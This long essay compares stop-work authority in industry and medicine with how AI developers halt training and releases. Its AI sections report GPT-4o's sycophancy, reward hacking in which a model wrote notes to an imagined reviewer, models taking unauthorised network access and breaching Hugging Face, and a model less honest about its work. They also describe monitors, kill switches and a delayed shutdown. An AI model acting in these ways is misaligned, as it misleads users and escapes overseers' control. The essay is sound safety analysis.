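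The study counted any job that a crew left, or considered leaving, unfinished at the planned time, which is a much broader category than jobs stopped because of danger. Crews handed jobs over because another team had better equipment, because the repair would outlast their shift or because it would cut off a neighbourhood's water around dinner time. They did not think of these handovers as safety decisions, though some made the work safer. Nobody asked them to justify a handover, and new operators learned when to hand over as part of the job.

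Crews rarely stopped work because of a written checklist. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to do. They carried on because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same impossible item. Havinga saw only one job stop over a checklist requirement, a repair inside a railway corridor that needed a rail observer. The operator knew the rule without opening the checklist, and the company could send an observer, so stopping led to a safer repair.

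The crews still kept going when a repair was urgent and no other crew was free. At the most remote depot, people heard what happened to the jobs they had handed back and worried more about burdening colleagues. Havinga and colleagues therefore recommend giving workers another way to get the job done, such as a specialist team to call. The study covers only one water company, and its crews had an unusual advantage because the dispatchers were miles away and had to rely on the crews' description of the job. But being able to hand a job to someone else may help explain the contrast with a rig or a cockpit. A rig crew cannot hand a well to another crew in the middle of a test, and a pilot who goes around still has to land the same aircraft.

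### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have mostly used training to get staff to speak up. Under the two-challenge rule, which began in aviation, staff are expected to raise a concern at least once more if the first attempt gets no proper response. Day and Paige describe a companion technique with three agreed phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Because the team has learned that these phrases mean the speaker wants to stop, the speaker does not have to find the words or worry about sounding rude.

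In a study published in 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to 40 anaesthesia trainees. Each trainee went through a simulated case in which senior staff made questionable decisions, then a teaching session, then a second case. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time, but did no better at challenging nurses. The study had no control group, and the trainees were practising what they had learned minutes before.

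Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. They gave 35 of them a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 had it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. The researchers scored the videos and found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations.

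Groups of that size would usually detect a rise from 50% to 80% of people speaking up but could easily miss a rise from 50% to 60%, so the workshop may have helped a little. The trial is still better evidence than the earlier study because it had a comparison group. In the discussions afterwards, the anaesthetists most often said they stayed silent because they were unsure about the problem. They also mentioned respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected, and an hour's workshop does little to change either.

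Training whole teams may work better. Day and Paige point to US veterans' hospitals, where surgical complications and deaths fell after a large team-training programme. Havinga and colleagues, who are more sceptical, accept that some assertiveness courses made people readier to challenge superiors during exercises. But they say research has not shown that crew resource management, the aviation-style team training behind many of these programmes, improves safety overall. Such programmes usually change several things at once, so even if one clearly succeeded, it would be uncertain how much speaking up had contributed.

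### False stops and stops with another motive

People can also stop work too often. A false stop can create a hazard, as when a repair crew walks away from an open hole in the road. Repeated false alarms also make people slower to respond, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission estimated in 2013 that 85% to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical action.

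Unlike a machine alarm, a person who calls a stop can explain what is wrong. Toyota's team leaders kept responding to calls because that was their job and most callers did need help. Alarm fatigue seems more likely when responding to a concern interrupts someone's main work and the concern usually turns out to be unfounded.

Canada has a rough figure for false stops. When its government narrowed the legal definition of danger, it said that officials had found no danger in more than 80% of work refusals over the previous ten years. Those refusals were not necessarily dishonest, since a worker can be reasonably worried and turn out to be wrong. Officials also see mainly the disputed cases, because employers and workplace committees settle the obvious ones first.

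Workers could also use a right to stop as leverage in a dispute about something else, and safety can be hard to separate from other motives. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners in Pennsylvania had walked out when the company brought back foremen who had falsified records of the airflow in the mine. The miners had a serious safety concern, because poor airflow can let explosive gas build up, but the walkout also put pressure on the company over whom it employed. The US Supreme Court ruled that an honest belief in the danger did not excuse the miners from their agreement to arbitrate. They would have needed objective evidence that the mine was abnormally dangerous.

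There is little evidence on how often workers abuse the right. Weber and colleagues and Havinga and colleagues did not set out to measure it, and the published results of the RAD Group's poll concern silence. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager quoted by Safety+Health, offers only his opinion that frequent stops point to a larger problem in the workplace, and he blames employers who assign unsafe work and rely on staff to refuse it. The research is also biased. After an explosion, investigators ask why nobody stopped the work, but nobody publishes an inquiry into an unnecessary stop. Misuse may therefore be more common than the literature suggests, though nothing in the literature indicates that it is nearly as common as silence.

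### Flight decks that accept false stops

American aircraft carriers are the best-known workplace that openly accepts false stops. Jets take off and land on a short, crowded deck, and much of the crew is very young. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of these ships, reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior, and must do so when the circumstances call for it. Havinga and colleagues cite the study as a founding example of front-line authority. Officers may review and criticise the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

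In an often-repeated story, a sailor lost a tool on the deck of an aircraft carrier and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine that sucks it in, so the crew sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while they searched. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him in a ceremony on deck. He had admitted his own mistake and caused an expensive disruption by doing so. More than half of the participants in the Deepwater Horizon review did not feel safe making that kind of report.

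The Navy can do this partly because it has prepared for interruptions. A pilot who cannot land can circle, refuel in the air or fly to an airfield ashore if one is close enough. The danger of failing to stop is also obvious to everyone on the deck. On a rig, the threat was thousands of metres below the crew and showed up as a puzzling number on a gauge. The carrier studies are good evidence that a strict hierarchy can give its lowest ranks this power and keep working, but they are descriptions by outside observers, and nobody has compared carriers that forgive false stops with carriers that punish them.

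### What a count of stops can tell

A company that records no stops may be very safe, or its staff may be silent. The number of justified stops depends on three things: how many dangerous situations arise (*D*), the share that somebody notices (*n*), and the share of those that somebody stops (*s*). False stops (*F*) come on top:

stops = *D* × *n* × *s* + *F*

Very different workplaces can produce the same number. In these invented examples there are no false stops.

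| Workplace | Dangerous situations | Noticed | Stopped, once noticed | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and people speak up | 10 | 90% | 90% | 8 |
| Dangerous, and people keep quiet | 100 | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| Dangerous, and people miss the signs | 100 | 8% | 100% | 8 |

The first workplace lets about two dangerous situations continue, and the other two let 92 continue. Ford's two cord pulls a week looked suspiciously low only because people knew roughly how many problems a truck line has.

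The IRMI article describes a safety manager at a construction company who called his stop-work policy a key reason for the company's improved safety record. He had introduced it about ten years earlier and could not recall anyone ever using it to stop work. He believed the policy encouraged quiet conversations that made stops unnecessary, and he may be right, but a lack of stops would be just as likely if workers had ignored the policy.

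Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and dropped objects, and show little about how well a company controls rare disasters, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016). The Deepwater Horizon was hosting a celebration of its record-low injury rates on the day of the blowout. A large number of safety reports can also mislead. Transocean required everyone on its rigs to hand in a safety observation card every day, so the number of cards measured compliance with that rule. The cards tended to record things that were easy to see, such as a colleague without safety glasses.

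A record of zero stops means little when there have been few chances to stop. If one job in 50 is dangerous and the crew halts every dangerous one, there is a 67% chance of no stops in 20 jobs. Over 200 jobs the chance falls to about 2%, so zero stops would suggest either that the work is safer than assumed or that the crew is not stopping dangerous jobs.

The best way to check whether people use their authority to stop is to measure separately how often they should have stopped. Aviation can do this because flight data show which approaches were unstable, regardless of what the pilots decided. Without those data, an airline would know only that its pilots made about 1,200 go-arounds per million approaches, and might think they were cautious.

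When a missed problem would do far more harm than an unnecessary stop, most stops should find nothing. If every stop at a workplace uncovers a defect, people there have probably learned to wait until they are certain.

When nobody can measure the danger directly, an employer can simulate it, as the Boston researchers did when they had actors make mistakes in front of the anaesthetists. A factory could slip a harmless faulty part onto the line, or a hospital could run a drill with a wrongly labelled syringe. Either could then count how many people notice and how many of those stop the work.

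## What AI developers have stopped, and who decided

OpenAI has admitted that it should have held back the GPT-4o update that some of its testers doubted. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, halted training runs, safety tests and one planned release. Both explained in some detail why they stopped but rarely said who made the decision, and neither appears to have published a rule that would let a tester order a stop.

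### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after adding GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

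Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

None of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of what it called "subjective flags". It launched the update, citing users' positive response.

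OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began the full rollback. OpenAI published its longer explanation on 2 May and called the launch "the wrong call".

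A tester with the right to stop the line could have delayed this launch, but the delay might not have prevented it. OpenAI has not said whether any tester asked for a delay or only passed on an impression. If someone had stopped the launch, investigators would have had a complaint about tone and no sycophancy test to run. They would have had to guess that the odd tone and the flattery had a common cause, or compare how the old and new models answered people who were upset or about to do something rash. The evidence that finally convinced OpenAI came from wide use, so another week of in-house testing could plausibly have found nothing.

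Waiting still looks like the better choice. The previous version was running, so a delay would only have meant that users got some improvements later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers complain about models that turn out fine, which would be the best guide to how much weight their complaints deserve. Suppose they had complained about all five major updates and been right once. With a one-in-five chance of a real problem and a check that finds half of such problems, stopping is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than ten times as much harm as the delay. A model that encourages impulsive decisions probably does that much harm in a product used as widely as ChatGPT.

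### Has OpenAI used its promise?

When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches on qualitative signals, it also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block release. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. For some launches, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model first and report back.

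OpenAI's promise covers how the company will decide, and it gives the testers no power of their own. OpenAI did not specify whose impression would count, how strong it had to be, how long a launch would wait or who could lift the block.

The company does not appear to have described any launch since then that it blocked on testers' impressions alone. Two decisions come fairly close.

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. The release had already been delayed once and was planned for the following week. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek account of a TechCrunch story. He also pointed out that OpenAI cannot recall weights once it publishes them, a reason for caution that does not apply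 to ChatGPT updates. The decision came from the company's leadership, and Altman did not mention any concern raised by a tester.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a closer match. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's AI newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributed the decision to safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

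In this case the test results supported the researchers' concerns, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would have done if the researchers had been worried but the scores had been good, as they were for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said whether the concerns or the test results came first. If the researchers noticed something odd and the tests then confirmed it, the case worked much as a stop on suspicion should.

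OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train the same base model further for later versions. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business. He may be right that OpenAI often sends models back. A company has little reason to announce that it has reworked an update nobody outside it expected, so OpenAI could have acted on its 2025 promise several times without the public knowing. It could settle this by publishing how many launches it has held on qualitative grounds, without revealing anything about the models.

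### The halts of 2026

Most of the halts that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 came before launch, during training or testing. The main source for Anthropic's halts is its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), and the main sources for OpenAI's are its own posts and press reports. Several halts involved reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and a program scores.

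| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards | One training run | Three days of training discarded | An earlier saved version and altered environments | Not stated |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | Changes to production training environments | About a month | New certification for each repaired environment | Not stated |
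| Anthropic, from April | Security risks growing faster than defences | Most new product features and some research | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team | The security team directed the effort |
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Unwanted behaviour during limited internal use | Staff access to one long-running model | Not stated | New tests, better training and a monitor | Not stated |
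| OpenAI, July | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Varied | Clearance of each workload | Not stated |
| OpenAI, summer | The breach, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for launch | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Not stated |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of safe behaviour from smaller runs | Not stated |
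| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's possible "critical" cyber capability | Astra work below a new security standard | Until each workload moved | Upgraded environments | The company, under its own framework |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access by models under test | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Brief for in-house tests, several weeks for training | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Not stated |
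| OpenAI, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs and better shutdown systems | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September | Researchers' concerns and poor test results | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | None; the base model goes on to further training | Not stated |

Only the last of these eleven halts kept a model from the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the company's largest run.

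### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February, during reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers and caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before these habits appeared, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

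Anthropic had noticed only some peculiar writing and did not wait for it to cause harm. The price was known in advance and small.

By spring, staff were producing environments faster than Anthropic could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix or remove them. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

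In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Each fixed environment needed a new certification before Anthropic would use it in another training run.

Anthropic froze changes but did not say that training stopped as well. A freeze on changes suited this problem because a backlog can shrink only when new work stops arriving faster than people can clear it. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them only after repairs. Anthropic has not published how many of these faults were serious, but that is a large share of environments to find faulty when they were already in use.

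### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed environments its monitors had correctly flagged, treating the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company did not say how many cases it found. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise.

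Anthropic did not explain why the reviewers got it wrong. Alarm fatigue is one likely reason, given how many flags they faced that spring. Stricter criteria alone would slow each dismissal and could lengthen the backlog, so improving the monitors matters at least as much.

Anthropic tested how much damage flawed environments can do by deliberately training a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had gamed or that reviewers had found open to gaming. The resulting model pursued high scores intensely and, in simulations, was willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them. The original model and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the same simulations. A model would get much less exposure from a few flawed environments that slip past a reviewer, and Anthropic was testing its own explanation for its own incidents. Still, the result is a reason to treat a wrongly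 dismissed flag as more than a clerical error.

The same difficulty would apply to a tester's flag, because whoever reviews it may be busy, sceptical or keen to get on with the work. At Virginia Mason, an alert could be overruled only if at least two senior people agreed. Anthropic has not said how many people it takes to dismiss a flag.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

OpenAI reopened access to its long-running model after replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One safeguard is a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This gives restart authority to the person whose work was interrupted,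 which keeps false stops short but leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. OpenAI said that the first version interrupted people too often and that it was tuning the system.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cleared its suspended research workloads one at a time. On 7 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and imposed a second wave of restrictions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before launch for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those at the "critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

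OpenAI stopped this work because of preliminary evidence that it could not dismiss, which is a low standard of proof. The rule worked on weak evidence because OpenAI had agreed in 2025 what would happen if a model might have reached the threshold, whereas no such threshold exists for a hunch about a model's tone.

The restrictions on Astra also left an unusually good record of how a partial stop affects a developer's use of computing capacity. In the following week, the capacity OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work used about a quarter of the capacity before the restrictions, and that total use fell by about 2%.

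Most of the hardware therefore stayed in use, and the main loss was the delay to Astra. OpenAI reported that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Because the rest of the work continues, these figures are good news for people who want to prevent one unsafe activity, but discouraging for people who hope such pauses will slow AI development as a whole.

The September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

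OpenAI set this condition and judged for itself when it had met it. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

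### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August procedure for security alarms is the most specific stop rule either company has published. It applies to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and to any use of Astra with tools. A concern goes through three steps before the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

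1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a detector finds something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing. A likely violation of a critical security boundary gets top priority.

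Fortune (2026) reported that the teams must pause the training run or evaluation immediately if they cannot show within their own 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Even if everyone keeps to the schedule, up to an hour can pass between the first concern and the pause.

This deadline puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Inconclusive data led to a decision to go ahead on the night before the Challenger launch, but under this rule it would lead to a pause. As a result, OpenAI will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. In an invented example, the system raises 100 top-priority alerts, of which five are real, and the teams clear 80% of the false ones in time. They would then pause for five real violations and 19 false alarms, so nearly four in five pauses would be unnecessary. That may well be reasonable, because a half-hour investigation is a minor disruption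 compared with a serious breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Unlike Toyota's fixed-position stop, the rule depends on somebody acting when time runs out. Three teams get the page, and the company's August post did not identify which team is responsible for pausing the run.

An incident in September exposed this weakness. CIOL, an Indian technology publication, reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after a research agent made an unauthorised outside connection. A human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, the pause came about two hours late. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended the job automatically.

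Detection and the human response were both quick in this case, but the rule failed when a person or software had to carry out the stop.

### Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each job must register and receive an identifier, and its owners must link it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model first checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After someone orders a stop, Control Room denies permission and the job gets no more output, though its other code may keep running. The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions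 temporarily to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, models stop producing output for every job it covers until the service is working again, The Indian Express reported. A fault in the safety system therefore causes a false stop, which delays research, rather than leaving jobs running unsupervised. OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models because research teams often change their own code, and a bug in that code could defeat a stop built into it.

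A person or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). CIOL described the person as a researcher. This is the closest thing to a frontline stop that the two companies have disclosed, but its reach is unclear because OpenAI has not said whether any researcher can stop a colleague's job or only their own, or who can let a stopped job continue.

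OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms, and CIOL found no independent test of its performance. Without those counts, outsiders cannot tell whether staff use Control Room freely or are afraid to use it.

Control Room would have shortened the September delay only if someone had ordered the stop, because its 35 seconds are counted from that order. Monitors can now order a stop themselves, depending on how serious the problem is. If OpenAI has decided when they can do so, September's confusion should not happen again.

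The system is also limited to research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that OpenAI has separate tools for taking down models that the public uses. A tester with doubts about a release candidate might be able to stop a research job running it, but this would not change the launch date.

### Who can say no

The people with formal authority over releases sit near the top of the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements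 that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure.

A tester could presumably raise a concern at one of these reviews. OpenAI's post does not describe a right to hold the model until someone has looked into the concern, or explain what would count as enough evidence. The reviews would be natural places for such a right, because a model already has to wait there.

At Anthropic, the clearest case of a decision made below the top leadership is the security drive that began in April. The security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. But the company's leaders must have agreed to this, and a security team is a specialised group with a mandate. The team was also responding to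 a general trend, so it did not have to make its case in the last days before a launch.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company attributed its summer pauses in training to needing time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. This explanation gives the purpose of the pauses and a way of knowing when to restart, but again doesn't identify who made the decision.

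McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that a developer's claim to be in control of its models can be checked only if it comes with a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Most of the 2026 disclosures include dates, some include numbers, and the stops they describe were used, but almost none include a named person.

McKee would give stop authority to a supervisor who answers for the result. That would have made clear who should end the September run, but it would not have helped the GPT-4o testers unless the supervisor had shared their unease. McKee examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule at a single point, adopted by one party without waiting for the others. Without waiting for its competitors or for a law, one laboratory could likewise give its testers a limited right to hold a release.

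## Where AI launches differ from assembly lines and operations

An assembly worker can check a part against a drawing and repeats the same job a minute later, and a surgical team can see its patient. Someone testing a new AI model may have no agreed standard to check it against and may not see the people it could harm, and the next launch may be months away. The company can also withdraw a faulty model after release, and its rivals gain while it delays a launch. Some of these differences weaken the case for letting testers hold a release, while others mainly change where in the process a stop belongs.

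### Borrowed cords in AI, retail and software

Few writers have applied stop-the-line authority to AI in any detail. The fullest proposal appears to be in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It is written for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). Citing Toyota's cord and stop-work authority, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. One designated colleague would carry out the halt. Whoever asked for it might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

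Her proposal concerns catastrophic dangers during training, in a project with no domestic competitor. It does not cover a tester who, a week before launch, thinks a chatbot's tone is slightly off. She also suggests further research on the use of stop-work authority in AGI development.

Amazon has used a cord for much more ordinary problems. Marc Onetto, who ran its operations and customer service until 2013, described it in McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce*. When a customer phoned about a recurring defect in a product, the service agent could take the product off the website until Amazon had fixed the defect. Onetto wrote that this eliminated tens of thousands of defects a year, and that 98% of cord pulls were for real defects.

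Michel Baudin, who blogs about manufacturing, responded in 2014 that calling this an andon cord was "a far-fetched metaphor". Toyota workers pull the cord when they notice anything wrong during production, whereas Amazon's agents removed finished products from sale after repeated complaints. This difference also helps explain the 98%, because customers had already found the defect by the time an agent acted. The figure is therefore poor evidence that people are usually right when they have only a hunch.

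By Baudin's test, a tester's hold on a release candidate is closer to Toyota's cord than Amazon's version was. The tester acts at the first sign of trouble, before any customer has the product, and the candidate stays where it is while someone investigates. Amazon's version is a better model for withdrawing a product that has already launched.

Software teams use "stop the line" mostly for faults that a computer can detect. Safari Books Online's *Being Agile* says a team should agree on what counts as a successful build (the program assembled from everyone's latest code). Each build then either succeeds or fails, and the team must repair a failure before doing any other work. Under a list of rules from ACCU, a programmers' association, a team has ten minutes to fix a broken build and may not add new code to it.

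At Dodo Pizza, a restaurant chain that writes its own software, the person responsible for a release announced a stop if the release took longer than 48 hours, according to an experience report published by Agile Alliance. All the teams then had to leave their new features and help get the release out. In the first two weeks, stops took up three of the ten working days, and half the teams missed their goals. The company calculated that it paid $87,300 in salaries during stops from November to February. One team broke the rule and kept adding code to try to meet its own deadline.

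For months the stops did little to speed up releases. The teams gathered, offered to help, were told they could not do much and went back to their desks. In February the line was stopped for seven days out of 20. Then one team took charge of finding the causes, and by March a release took four to five hours and there were no stops. This is one company's account of itself, but the failure resembles those at car plants that installed cords but assigned nobody to respond to them.

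Excella, an American IT consultancy, tried a cord that depended on people speaking up. Ayers and Cohen (2019) described in *Andon Cords in Development Teams* how anyone on their team could type "Andon" into a chat channel, which set off a red light and an inflatable dancing figure. Everyone was supposed to stop and help. The team pulled the cord about twice a week at first and had stopped using it within two months. Although nobody had threatened them and the cord was meant to be fun, people did not want to admit that they were stuck on something simple, or to interrupt colleagues who looked busy.

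Over the same two months, the average time to finish a task rose from three days to 11. It fell to two days after the team revived the cord. But the team revived it partly by letting people pull it for reasons unrelated to the work, and later gave out play money for pulls, so the count no longer measured only problems. At the end of the project, people were still reluctant to pull the cord when a colleague seemed stuck. Holding a release is harder, because the tester has to question work that many colleagues believe they have finished.

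*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can install. A written right to stop is easy to copy, but the help that workers get when they stop the line takes more time and money to reproduce.

### Judging a model without a drawing

An assembly-line worker who finds a loose bolt can point to the required tightness, but nobody has specified how warm a chatbot should be. Two experienced testers can disagree about its tone without either being wrong. If a launch hold depends on one person's taste, the team that built the model has no way to satisfy the objection.

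Some writers therefore want developers to withhold any model that reaches a measurable limit. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue for thresholds that mark when a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set these limits, because a company has an interest in its own product. Developers have already adopted the general idea of such limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares a dozen companies' policies, lists commitments to halt deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

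A threshold applies the same standard to every model, and enforcing it doesn't require the courage it takes to stop a launch on a suspicion. But it works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and learned to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. Toyota uses automatic stops for known faults and gives workers a cord to pull for the rest. An AI developer can likewise set thresholds for known dangers and let employees stop a launch over others.

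AI testers can have a written standard to compare a model with. At OpenAI, for example, a tester can cite a passage of the Model Spec and attach a reply that seems to break it. The Model Spec leaves a lot to judgment, but citing it can turn "this feels off" into a claim that a colleague can examine.

The previous version of the model is another partial standard. Suppose a tester thinks the new one flatters people. A colleague could show the tester ten unlabelled pairs, each with one reply from each version, and ask which reply came from the new model. Random guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. A good score would establish that the tester had noticed a real difference, though not that the difference was harmful. The next step would be to run both versions on prompts where flattery could hurt someone.

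The lack of a standard makes the check harder and slower, which lowers *r* in the break-even formula. It rules out a stop only when the tester and the investigators together cannot think of anything to try.

### A car every minute, a model every few months

According to O'Reilly's *Build a Culture of Stopping to Fix Problems*, Ohno used to say that a problem found when the line stops should be fixed by the next morning, because a line making a car a minute will have the same problem again tomorrow. At 55 seconds a car, an unrepaired fault would affect about 980 cars on one line in a day of two seven-and-a-half-hour shifts, while stopping for a minute to fix it would delay production by only about one car.

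OpenAI launched five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate a company can't learn much from its stops. If one launch in five has a serious fault, five years would bring 25 launches, about five of them faulty, which is too few to tell which testers have good instincts. Staff would also get little practice at answering a call, whereas a Georgetown team leader might get 25 in a shift. And every hold would come when a delay was most conspicuous.

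Launches are much less frequent than the work that precedes them, which is a strong argument against relying on a single right to stop at the launch meeting. McKee and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions include which training environments to filter out, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Training environments are probably the closest thing an AI company has to parts on an assembly line. Staff produce them in large numbers, a faulty one can spoil several runs, and a repair benefits every later run that uses it. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over a tenth of the environments in its production mix. If staff had the right to pull a single suspicious environment, they would use it regularly with little disruption each time, and they would learn whether the company responds when they do.

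Hastings-Woodhouse would add scheduled checkpoints before and after pre-training, before staff use the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or computing power. At each checkpoint, which resembles the surgical time-out, the technical team would have to persuade the board that it was safe to continue. She also proposes a separate right to halt a run, which would cover the periods between checkpoints.

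Software developers have dealt with the problem of rare releases by making each release small. Ayers and Cohen's team released code more than ten times a day and could get a correction to users within half an hour, so pausing over a doubt about one change did not delay many others. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so pausing over a doubt about its tone would have delayed all of them.

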